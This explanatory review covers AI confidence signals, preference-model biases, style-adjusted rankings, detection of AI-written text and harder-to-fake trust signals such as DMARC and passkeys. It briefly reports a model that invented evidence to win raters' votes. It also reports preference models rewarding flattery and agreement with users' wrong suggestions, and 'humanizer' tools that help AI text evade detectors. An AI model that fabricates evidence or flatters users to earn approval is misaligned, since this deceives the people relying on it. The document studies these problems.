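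Those probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher probability 75 to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only about 59 to 60% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that readers did not get from the explanations.

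In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were least confident in answers with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They told them apart 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time with explanations of about nine words that gave only the answer and a level of confidence.

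Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They did this by keeping only the cases where it already matched. In those cases, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions did not improve. Most participants didn't know the subjects, so learning that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. Such a warning might help more in everyday use, where people can look things up.

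A more recent experiment shows that the placement of hedges matters. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI system was wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong turns, down from 59%, with no significant change in how often they accepted correct ones.

No real system can detect its own errors perfectly. The researchers also let the system hedge according to its own uncertainty, and 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct turns. Acceptance of the wrong turns it hedged fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of correct turns fell by a similar amount, and neither change was statistically significant. Poorly placed hedges may just make people trust the system less overall. A numerical estimate, such as "70% sure", would at least let someone check later how often the system was right.

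### Can developers fix the scores?

Trying to remove a preference model's bias toward one cue, such as length, can create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems, using correct answers that averaged 171 words, padded versions of the same answers that averaged 477, and wrong answers of about 184. An older preference model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but often chose it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the short wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

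Bharadwaj and colleagues tried retraining. They took answers that raters had rejected, had a model add jargon, padding or another unwanted feature, and trained the preference models to score these versions below the answers that raters had preferred. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a standard test of preference models, but the results varied by feature:

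| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The method worked well where preference models had given a feature far more weight than people did. The models had given lists and flattery no more weight than people did, so the extra training left them giving those features too little.

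Fein and colleagues developed a method that needs no retraining. A preference model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before giving it a score. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference as a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each answer:

new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far an answer lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

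Removing the hedging direction reduced the penalty in all five models, and average accuracy on a broad test stayed at 70.1%. The models still tended to favor direct answers when they had identified the correct answer and hedged answers when they had not, which is close to what a developer would want.

Removing the influence of confidence from a preference model's scores can also remove useful information. In a related test, the researchers labeled answers as low, medium or high confidence and measured how well the label each model favored correlated with whether the answer was right. After the correction, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, whose label preferences had already been fairly sensible. A weaker correction avoided the loss. Developers would therefore need to test the method on each preference model before using it.

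The same approach failed for flattery. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. This is understandable, since agreeing with a user's suggestion is often correct.

### Rankings that adjust for style

Ratings also determine which models look best on public leaderboards. The French government runs a website, compar:IA, where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, which it turns into a ranking using the Bradley–Terry formula. The website's developers caution in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) that positions are only indicative, because they depend on who votes and what they ask.

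A basic Bradley–Terry ranking credits a model for everything that wins votes, including length. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite two attempts from 2024 to correct for this, one using votes from Chatbot Arena and the other a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a model is the judge. The usual approach is to add a term for style to the formula:

log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (length of A − length of B)

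The statistician estimates w from all the votes together, then ranks the models by strength alone. Lists, headings and bold type can have their own terms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is a log odds of 0.41. A's answers are one unit longer, and across all votes each extra unit of length adds 0.30 to the log odds. Length therefore accounts for most of A's lead. The remaining difference in strength is 0.11, so A would win only about 53% of votes if the answers were equally long.

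An adjusted measure can also show whether a fix to a preference model has helped. Fein and colleagues had five preference models pick the best of 64 answers to each question, before and after removing the direction for length. For four of the five, the answers picked after the removal did better on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

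Adjusting for length can underrate a model whose answers are longer because they are more complete. The formula discounts useful detail along with padding, and it corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. A ranking that adjusts for length and lists would still reward a model for inventing evidence, as the model trained by Wen and colleagues did, if voters believed that evidence.

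## Has flawless prose become the new warning sign?

Misspellings used to lower readers' trust, but some readers now trust a message more if it contains a typo, because the typo suggests that a person wrote it. They are suspicious of polished prose, and of words and punctuation they associate with chatbots.

### Typos as a sign of a human author

beSpacific's *The Typo Vibe Shift*, an excerpt from a 2026 article in The Atlantic, reports that some job applicants add typos to their cover letters to show that AI didn't write them. Celebrities and chief executives win praise for sounding authentic in emails full of errors. Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, found in 2006 that spelling mistakes in dating profiles put people off. She now thinks a typo may show that you cared enough to write the message yourself.

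These anecdotes don't show how many applicants add typos or whether it helps them. Vermes's *People Are Loading Their Writing With Typos to Prove They’re Not AI* largely retells the same article, so the two reports are not independent evidence. The Atlantic also mentions a 2024 study in which people felt warmer towards customer-service chatbots that made errors and corrected them. But that study was about how likable chatbots seem, not whether typos reveal a human author.

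Clean prose may be poor evidence that a machine wrote a text, even if a typo is good evidence that a person did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI writes half of all messages, and that typos appear in 30% of human messages and 1% of AI-written ones. A message with a typo then has a 97% chance of coming from a person. But a clean message has only a 59% chance of coming from AI, because most human messages are clean too. Clean prose would be even weaker evidence in newspaper articles and other text that editors have checked.

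### When errors suggested a machine

A few years ago, readers were slightly more suspicious of flawed prose than of flawless prose. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or a language model had written a profile for a job, dating or home-rental website. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time. Neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped.

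The researchers compared the features that swayed readers with those that actually distinguished the texts, much as in the lens model:

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers called it AI-written | Odds that it was AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |

Readers treated bad grammar as a weak sign of AI, but it was slightly more common in the profiles written by people. A separate group of readers found grammatical problems in 19.6% of the human profiles and 14.8% of the generated ones. Today's rule, that flawless prose suggests AI, would have worked slightly better even then, but only slightly, because about 80% of human profiles and 85% of generated ones had no such problems.

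Participants in a study by Jakesch and colleagues tended to think that a person had written profiles that mentioned family or used the first person, although neither feature distinguished human-written profiles from generated ones. The researchers trained software to predict these judgments and used it to select generated profiles that would seem human. Readers judged 65.7% of those to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Knowing which cues readers used was enough to get this result without improving the language model's writing.

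### Readers who can tell

Some people are much better at spotting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine people to read nonfiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by language models. In the first round, the four who didn't use language models for writing did no better than guessing. The five who often did caught 93% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Over five rounds, these five experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

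The experts knew that people make more grammatical errors than AI does, while the other readers believed the reverse. But the experts mentioned grammar and punctuation in only 25% of their explanations, compared with 53% for vocabulary and 36% for sentence structure, such as a habit of listing exactly three things. So their success doesn't show that flawless grammar is enough to identify AI writing.

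The experts' cues could also go out of date. One expert, who treated slang and contractions as signs of a person, caught at least 87% of AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% when a newer model wrote more informally, and none when the researchers told the model which signs to avoid. The majority vote stayed accurate because the other experts relied on different cues. The researchers listed avoiding dashes as a habit of AI, but many readers now see the long dash as a mark of a chatbot.

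Feedback can help people learn to recognize AI text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those told the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't. Without feedback, people were wrong more often than right when they felt most confident. They also tended to think the passage they found easier to read was the human one, so they did not treat fluency as a warning sign.

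Outside an experiment, people who suspect that an email was written by AI rarely find out whether they were right. Brief training may not make up for this lack of feedback. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) found that neither basic training nor personal experience of an illness helped people tell AI-written health advice from human advice.

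*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people generally can't identify AI content reliably. Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly better than chance. This count is too pessimistic, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. In one study, two people who assess applications identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result couldn't count as clearly better than chance because there were only two of them. Overall, the evidence suggests that most people are poor at spotting AI text, but a few experienced readers are very good at it.

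### Do people suspect AI without a prompt?

People can react strongly when they know AI wrote a message, yet not suspect AI use on their own. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email, such as a thank-you note from a friend or a job applicant's cover letter. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers told each group something different about who wrote them. Participants then rated the sender on ten traits, including sincerity and diligence. The scores below are in standardized units, where zero is about average.

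| What participants heard about the email | Impression of the sender |
| --- | --- |
| The sender wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be by the sender or by AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing rated the sender as highly as those who believed the sender had written every word. A mere mention of AI lowered the rating somewhat. If people in that group averaged the two known cases according to how likely each seemed, they put the chance of AI at about 19%:

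(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.19

Zhu and Molnar consider the 19% guess too trusting, because 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that figure doesn't measure the share of messages that involved AI. Participants had used AI this way on an average of 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16%, so 19% may be a sensible guess. The people who were told nothing seem to be the ones who ignored the possibility of AI use.

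A second experiment seven months later, with 654 people, gave the same result for text messages, a dating profile and a social media post. In *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, Dolan (2026) reports that even people who often sent AI-written messages were no more suspicious of others. This gives writers a reason to keep quiet about using AI. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, readers didn't suspect AI behind well-written public health messages, but found the messages less credible when a label disclosed its use. Disclosing it only afterwards damaged trust in the source.

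These messages were hypothetical or experimental, and people may be warier when they have a decision to make. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program that bans AI-written essays. According to a detector, 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one.

Five admissions officers also judged a sample of essays. They would find an AI-written essay more suspicious than a human-written one about 70% of the time. They gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers accounted for the essays' measured quality and whether the detector had classed them as AI-written. An applicant who writes without AI can therefore lose marks if an officer wrongly suspects the essay. In real admissions decisions, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point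 lower chance of admission among otherwise similar applicants, although the researchers can't rule out that unmeasured differences explain the gap.

### "AI-generated" as an insult

Hindi (2026) writes in *Does a typo prove you're human?* that "Did AI write that?" has become an insult online. To study how book buyers make this accusation, Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, had a language model score 863 reviews of Amazon bestsellers that gave three stars or fewer. Only 4.4% accused the book of being AI-written, but the share was 35% (13 of 37) for books about generative AI. The next highest share was 5.7%, for gardening books.

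Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as ChatGPT replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about formulaic or shallow writing. These reviewers had already decided that the book was bad, so their label isn't separate evidence of low quality.

Dibia didn't establish which books AI had written. Books about generative AI may attract more suspicion because their readers have AI in mind, but more of them may also be AI-written.

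### How AI-text detectors work

AI-text detectors replace a reader's hunch with a calculation. The oldest kind measures how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text and estimates the probability, p, of each word given the words before it. The detector then combines these into the text's perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity because such models favor likely words, but plain or formal human prose can be predictable too. A second kind of detector, such as Binoculars, is designed to allow for this by comparing the probabilities that different models give to the same text. A third kind is trained on labeled examples, as phishing filters are, in this case examples of human and AI writing. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero are of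 this kind.

The best detectors rarely mistake human writing that predates ChatGPT for AI text. The Decoder describes a test by the research group Epoch AI on 495 such passages, in which Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19. None of the three missed more than 0.7% of ordinary AI text, but they missed more when a model imitated a particular author's style. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) found that the leading general chatbots now match specialized detectors, with almost no false positives on 9,687 human documents.

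BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI-generated.

Even accurate detection of AI wording doesn't show whether the AI edited the text or wrote it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce new versions of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, some by only improving the author's abstract and others by writing a new one from the article. They then ran the results through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors.

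| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Author's abstract, improved by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract by AI | 97% | 84% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

An author who openly uses AI to improve a paragraph is therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who disguises a wholly AI-written one. The instructions allowed more than grammar corrections, so lighter editing might be flagged less often. Karr and colleagues recommend checking drafts and revision histories before accusing anyone.

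Disguising AI-written text also makes a flag weaker evidence of AI use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is 90 essays. If it catches 97% of the AI-written essays, about 8% of the flagged students are innocent. If every AI user runs their essay through a humanizer and 96% of those essays go undetected, the detector catches only 40, and about 70% of the flagged students are innocent.

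### Are detectors unfair to second-language writers?

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged a large proportion of these essays but rarely flagged writing by native speakers. One likely reason is that second-language writers often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their prose more predictable.

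*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that the detector company Turnitin replied that its own tool showed a significant gap only for texts under 300 words. In more independent evidence from Isley and colleagues, GPTZero flagged virtually none of the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, and they found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants or people who took English tests more often than others. Applicants to a competitive master's program probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates, so this doesn't rule out bias against other groups, but it does show that the 2023 result no longer describes all detectors.

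Other detectors still do badly. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that second-language writers wrote before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector that relied on word predictability. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so these rates don't measure bias against second-language writers.

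Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. If second-language style caused the false alarms, editing should have reduced them. The false alarm rate fell from 17% to 8% for one detector, MAGE, but rose from 25% to 32% for another, Fast-DetectGPT, so no single way of writing English would have avoided false alarms from all 13 detectors.

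With the best detectors, second-language writers may now face more risk from correct detections than from false ones. In Isley and colleagues' data, 69% of international applicants submitted an AI-written essay in 2025, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. Some people use AI to express their own ideas in better English. Even when a detector correctly identifies AI wording in their text, a teacher who treats the flag as proof of cheating may be mistaken.

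### Is AI authorship a sign of dishonesty or low quality?

Whether AI use shows dishonesty depends on the rules. In the master's program that Isley and colleagues studied, applicants had signed a statement that they hadn't used AI, so an AI-written essay was evidence that the applicant had signed a false statement. Nobody signs such a statement for an ordinary work email, so using AI to write one isn't evidence of dishonesty.

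AI use is also a weak clue to fraud when honest people use AI too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI writes 90% of fraudulent emails and 50% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If 2% of all emails are fraudulent, learning that AI wrote one raises the chance of fraud only to about 3.5%. Fraudsters can also write convincing lies without AI.

The link between AI use and quality also varies. Among the master's applicants, AI use was mostly unrelated to test scores, and AI-written essays were better on average. At *Organization Science*, heavily AI-written papers did worse, perhaps mainly because of who submitted them. That pattern may change as more authors adopt AI.

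### How long can a typo remain a good sign?

A writer can get typos in an AI-written message by asking for them. Meng and colleagues did this with fake product reviews, and shoppers couldn't tell the fakes from real ones. In the earlier invented example, if AI users start putting typos in 20% of their messages, the chance that a message with a typo came from a person falls from 97% to 60%.

This cue is fragile because it fails Spence's condition for a costly signal. Adding a typo is no harder for an AI user than for someone who writes every word, so typos can't distinguish the two once both know that readers look for them. Other signs of AI are also easy to remove. A writer can tell a chatbot to avoid certain words or long dashes, and a developer can change the style of millions of chatbot conversations by releasing one new model.

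Typos will probably last longest as a sign of a human author in casual messages, where people have little reason to fake them. They are less reliable in cover letters, because applicants have an incentive to seem human. But an applicant who adds a typo on purpose risks looking careless to a recruiter who still treats typos as a bad sign.

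## Should evaluators ignore the writing altogether?

Ignoring the writing means giving it zero weight. An evaluator could also give it a small positive weight, or a negative one that counts polish against a work. The best choice depends on how well good writing still predicts good work, and on how authors respond, since authors who know that polish raises their marks have a reason to add more of it.

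### Why less weight can mean fewer mistakes

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model an evaluator who relies on something people can inflate, such as a test score or the text of a website. Each person has a natural level, which the evaluator wants to know, and a gaming ability, which varies from person to person. The evaluator sees only

observed level = natural level + m × weight × gaming ability,

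where m is how easy the feature is to inflate. More weight leads to more inflation. Because some people inflate more than others, the feature also becomes less informative.

In the main example, m is 1, and natural level and gaming ability vary equally and independently. If the evaluator gives the feature no weight, nobody inflates it, and the data seem to justify a weight of 1. At that weight people do inflate it, and the new data justify only 0.5. People then inflate it less, so the next data justify 0.8. The weight eventually settles at 0.68, where the data justify the weight already in use.

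Frankel and Kartik prove that the evaluator can do better by committing in advance to a lower weight, here 0.59. Since 0.68 is the best fit to the data it produces, lowering it slightly does almost no direct harm to accuracy. It also discourages inflation, which makes the data more informative. The table uses their formula to compare the average squared errors and adds a case where the feature is ten times as easy to inflate.

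| | Weight, m = 1 | Error | Weight, m = 10 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use the weight that fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Committing helps only modestly here, and ignoring the feature is much worse than either committing or not committing. Committing can help far more when the people who inflate the feature most have the lowest natural levels of it. That may be relevant to writing, since weaker writers often gain most from AI.

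The commitment is hard to keep. At a weight of 0.59, people inflate less, so the data they produce would justify a weight of 0.74. If an evaluator then uses the higher weight, people learn to inflate again. Competition adds to the temptation, because a college that relies less on test scores than its rivals may choose worse students.

The advice can also reverse if the evaluator values the ability to game the evaluation. An agency hiring someone to write advertisements, for example, may care how well applicants can polish a text.

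### When reviewing does more harm than good

Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, apply similar reasoning to journals. In their model, authors divide their effort between substance and presentation. The comparison is with an online platform that runs the same automated checks as the journal but doesn't judge whether a paper matters. The journal's endorsement can reward both kinds of effort, and it leads to more substantive work than the platform only if

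s_y / s_x < κ / ρ.

The terms are:

- s_y, how much extra presentation raises the chance of acceptance
- s_x, how much extra substance raises it
- κ (kappa), the cost of presentation
- ρ (rho), how strongly presentation competes with substance for the author's time

If polish gets easier to produce but still competes for time as much as before, κ falls and ρ doesn't, so the threshold falls. A review process that was once harmless can then reduce substantive work even though the reviewers haven't changed.

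An author's best choice of substantive effort, per unit of ability, is

x = (κA − ρB) / (χκ − ρ²),

where χ (chi) is the cost of substance, and A and B are the total rewards for substance and presentation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that χ is 1 and ρ is 0.1. The platform's authors get rewards of 1 for substance and 0.15 for presentation. The journal adds 0.2 and 0.06, so its reviewers reward presentation 0.3 times as much as substance.

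| Cost of presentation (κ) | Threshold (κ/ρ) | Substantive effort, platform | Substantive effort, journal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

When writing becomes easier to polish, authors polish more and have less time for research, so they do less substantive work in both places. The journal makes this worse once the threshold drops below 0.3.

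The full condition replaces κ/ρ with (κ + λρ)/(ρ + λχ), where λ (lambda) is the burden that presentation places on everyone else when it earns rewards without helping readers. Setting λ to zero, as above, means judging the journal only by how much substantive work it encourages.

### When polish takes no effort

The result changes if an author can polish a paper by pressing a button. Polishing then takes no time away from substantive work, so ρ is zero and the formula for effort reduces to A/χ. In the invented example, substantive effort is 1 on the platform and 1.2 at the journal, however easy polishing becomes and however much reviewers like polish. Any remaining harm comes through λ.

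Bichler and Gopal also consider what happens when κ and ρ both fall. Substantive work can then rise or fall, depending on which drops faster. Asking a chatbot to tidy a finished draft takes only a few minutes of a researcher's time, which is close to the push-button case, while spending days generating and comparing versions is closer to the case in the table.

Even if authors work just as hard, reviewers still have to tell good papers from bad ones. If every paper reaches the same high level of polish, reviewers can't infer anything about substance from presentation, and ignoring presentation doesn't make their judgments less accurate.

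### Would reviewers adjust by themselves?

In Bichler and Gopal's model, polish remains a useful cue to substance among genuine papers because able authors produce more of both. As polish becomes easier to produce, the weight on polish that best predicts substance can even rise while the threshold falls.

In one of Bichler and Gopal's examples, κ drops from 0.005 to 0.004. The best-fitting weight rises from 0.28 to 0.46 as the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The journal goes from encouraging more substantive work than the platform (0.86 against 0.82) to encouraging slightly less (0.75 against 0.77). They caution that such a reversal requires polish to take far less effort than substance, and don't suggest that it is typical.

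The result depends heavily on the assumption that able authors polish more. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) instead assumes that authors decide how much to polish before they know how good their paper will be. In that case, polish is unlikely to track quality closely, and reviewers lose little by ignoring it.

The best weight to give polish also depends on how common polished but insignificant papers are. In another of Bichler and Gopal's examples, the best-fitting weight is 0.16 when such papers make up 0.5% of those that reviewers can't readily dismiss, and −0.14 when they make up 4%. At 4%, penalizing polish works better than ignoring it if the number of genuine submissions stays the same. But at 5% the weight jumps to 0.49, because rewarding polish leads genuine authors to make their papers more polished than the insignificant ones, and polish becomes informative again. An editor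 who tries to fine-tune the weight to suit the submissions would therefore also change the submissions.

### What is proved, and what the review data show

Bichler and Gopal prove the threshold condition, which also applies to journals that accept papers above a cutoff or fill a fixed quota, as long as reviewers combine substance and presentation into a single score. They checked the algebra of the basic version with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The extension to cutoffs and quotas and the results about how reviewers adjust have only written proofs.

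The proofs depend on assumptions, including that authors' costs follow a particular formula and that authors always put some effort into both substance and presentation. The model also holds fixed the cost of deciding what to study and interpreting the results, although AI may help with that too. Nobody has measured κ or ρ for real authors, so the model can't show that any journal has crossed the threshold.

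Bichler and Gopal also analyzed 150,634 reviews from the machine learning conference ICLR, from 2024 to 2026. ICLR reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately. The analysis compared reviewers of the same paper, accounting for their other scores and their confidence. In 2024 and 2025, a reviewer who scored presentation one point higher gave an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher. This link was roughly 40% as strong as the one for contribution.

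Using 0.4 as s_y/s_x in the formula would be a mistake. A reviewer who likes a paper may raise every score, so the presentation score need not have caused the higher rating. Reviewers may also give higher presentation scores for clarity that helps people assess the evidence, whereas the model is about polish beyond that point. The data also don't show whether reviewers give presentation more weight as good presentation becomes easier to produce. From 2024 to 2025, the importance of presentation relative to contribution rose slightly in the ratings but fell in the acceptance decisions.

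### A 1,500-word brief

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes a more radical change. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief explaining their idea and its value, with an unlimited appendix containing the methods, data, results and related work. People would judge only the brief, asking whether the idea is worth pursuing, whether the approach is convincing and whether the likely gains justify the effort. AI models would check the appendix by recalculating statistics, rerunning code and querying the data again. Reviewers would see the resulting checklist, and a paper would have to pass both the human review and the AI check.

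Journals such as *Nature* and *Science* already pair a short article with a long supplement. Machine learning conferences also limit the main text and allow long appendices, yet Kostakos thinks their reviewing crisis may be the worst of all. He blames this on conferences shortening the text without changing what reviewers do with it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing the narrative paper with a package that software can navigate and verify, which would include the failed attempts that papers usually leave out.

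Kostakos calls the proposal a provocation and leaves open how many people should judge a brief and who would check the AI checkers. He cites no sources. He drafted parts of the text with a language model and says readers shouldn't mind that.

Some evidence suggests that people and models look at different parts of a paper. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had four recent models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027. On average, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from 2021 to 2024. People often criticized the opening pages, where authors explain why a problem matters, but the models almost never did.

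The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the papers given to models had appendices of at least 15 pages, while the minimum in the human sample was 10. The models were also writing ordinary reviews, not rerunning code. Ghosh and colleagues found that the models often raised minor technical points or asked for more experiments, so a checklist from such a model could be long but not useful.

People may not do their half of the work either. In the reviews posted for ICLR 2027, the appendix figure rose to 27.6%, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to reviewers using the latest models. Kostakos concedes that a reviewer could still give the brief to a chatbot, but expects people to be more willing to answer a few questions about a short text themselves.

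### What would a reviewer lose?

Judging research by a short brief may reward salesmanship. Kostakos replies that a seductive brief would fail if its claims didn't match a sound appendix. That check should catch invented results, but not exaggerated claims about the importance of sound ones. Bichler and Gopal point out that valid but insignificant papers pass technical checks, so under this proposal evaluators would rely mainly on the brief to screen them out. The brief would also be easy to generate. On Freelancer.com, short tailored proposals stopped predicting good work once workers could produce them with AI, and research briefs could lose their value as a signal in the same way.

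Judgments of worth are also subjective. Kostakos accepts this, but argues that reviewers already present their tastes as judgments of soundness, and that others could challenge those tastes more easily if reviewers stated them openly. The ICLR data partly support him. Agreement between reviewers of the same paper was only about 0.16 for soundness and 0.19 for contribution, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Judging worth instead of soundness might therefore not make reviews much less consistent, but with so little agreement, a decision by two or three people would depend heavily on who they were.

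The proposal suits some fields much better than others. A philosopher's essay has no code to rerun, and its merit may lie in how each step of the argument is worded. Kostakos would put the whole essay in the appendix and use the brief to summarize its argument and explain why it matters. The people deciding whether to accept the essay would then judge a summary, while a model checked the argument. It would make more sense here for people to read the essay.

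Clear prose also helps readers find merit and error, which may partly explain why economists rated edited papers more highly in the experiment by Feld and colleagues. A reviewer who can't work out what a paper claims can't judge whether the claim is true. Bichler and Gopal suggest that such reviewers name the claims or evidence they can't assess. The author can then respond to those specific points, and the reviewer doesn't have to penalize awkward sentences whose meaning is plain.

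Ignoring presentation can still make selection less accurate if presentation predicts substance. In Bichler and Gopal's model, this loss is small when reviewers read carefully, because they learn little from polish that they haven't already learned from the work. The loss is larger when they skim, which is also when they are most likely to rely on polish. Telling hurried reviewers to ignore the writing, without giving them more time, could therefore leave them with little basis for judging the work.

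Bichler and Gopal recommend a less drastic change than Kostakos does. Reviewers would still read the paper, but the review form would require them to state its contribution, its importance and the supporting evidence before recommending a decision. Bichler and Gopal propose comparing this form with the usual one, and separately showing reviewers versions of a paper that differ only in polish. Combining the two tests would show whether the new form stops reviewers from favoring the more polished version. If it didn't, journals would need to change more than the form.

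## Which signals are harder to fake, and what do they cost?

Readers who can't judge senders by their prose need other evidence. Three questions help in choosing it:

- Does it cost dishonest or unable senders more than honest, able ones when both have a language model?
- Can the receiver check it?
- What does it cost honest people?

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, required people who reported security flaws to declare whether they had used AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. The declaration was a poor signal because lying took no effort, the maintainers couldn't check the answers, and people who admitted using AI drew suspicion on themselves.

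### Identity and channel

A fraudster can imitate a bank's style much more easily than they can send mail from its domain, the part of the address after the @. The bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and those servers add a cryptographic signature to each message. A language model doesn't help anyone forge that signature. The receiving mail service checks the sending server against the list and verifies the signature. Under a standard called DMARC, it also checks that the domain that passed matches the one in the visible sender address. The bank can ask mail services to reject messages that fail.

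These checks show which domain sent a message, but not who owns the domain. A fraudster can register a lookalike domain, set up its authentication correctly and pass. A message from a coworker's hacked account passes too. Messages from honest senders sometimes fail, because forwarding and mailing lists can break the checks, and small organizations may not know how to set them up.

Passkeys protect people even after they have fallen for the message. When you register with a website, your device creates a pair of keys for that site's domain and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a random number and your device signs it with the private key, but only if the browser is on the same domain. A fake site on another domain gets nothing it can use, however convincing it looks. In the hospital experiment by Tolsdorf and colleagues, 26% of staff used a fake login form. If the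 hospital had accepted only passkeys, those staff would have had no password to give away.

In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, lists the project's defenses, which include strong two-factor login for everyone who can change its code (Stenberg, 2026). Some two-factor systems are weaker than passkeys because people can type a texted code into a fake site. Even with passkeys, a fraudster may persuade a help desk to reset the account, and an honest user who loses their only device may be locked out.

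Websites also depend on companies that vouch for their identity by issuing certificates. In October 2026, curl's maintainers removed the three main certificates of one such company, eMudhra, from their published list of trusted certificates, as Stenberg (2026) reports in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. When software stops accepting a company's certificates, legitimate websites that bought them may stop working for some users until they get new ones.

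The simplest way to check a request to send money or change bank details is to call the person on a number you already had. A fraudster who controls their email usually can't answer their phone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm gets 200 such requests a year and each call takes five minutes. The calls would take about 17 hours a year, which is worthwhile if they stop one $20,000 fraud, but the firm couldn't call about every email it receives.

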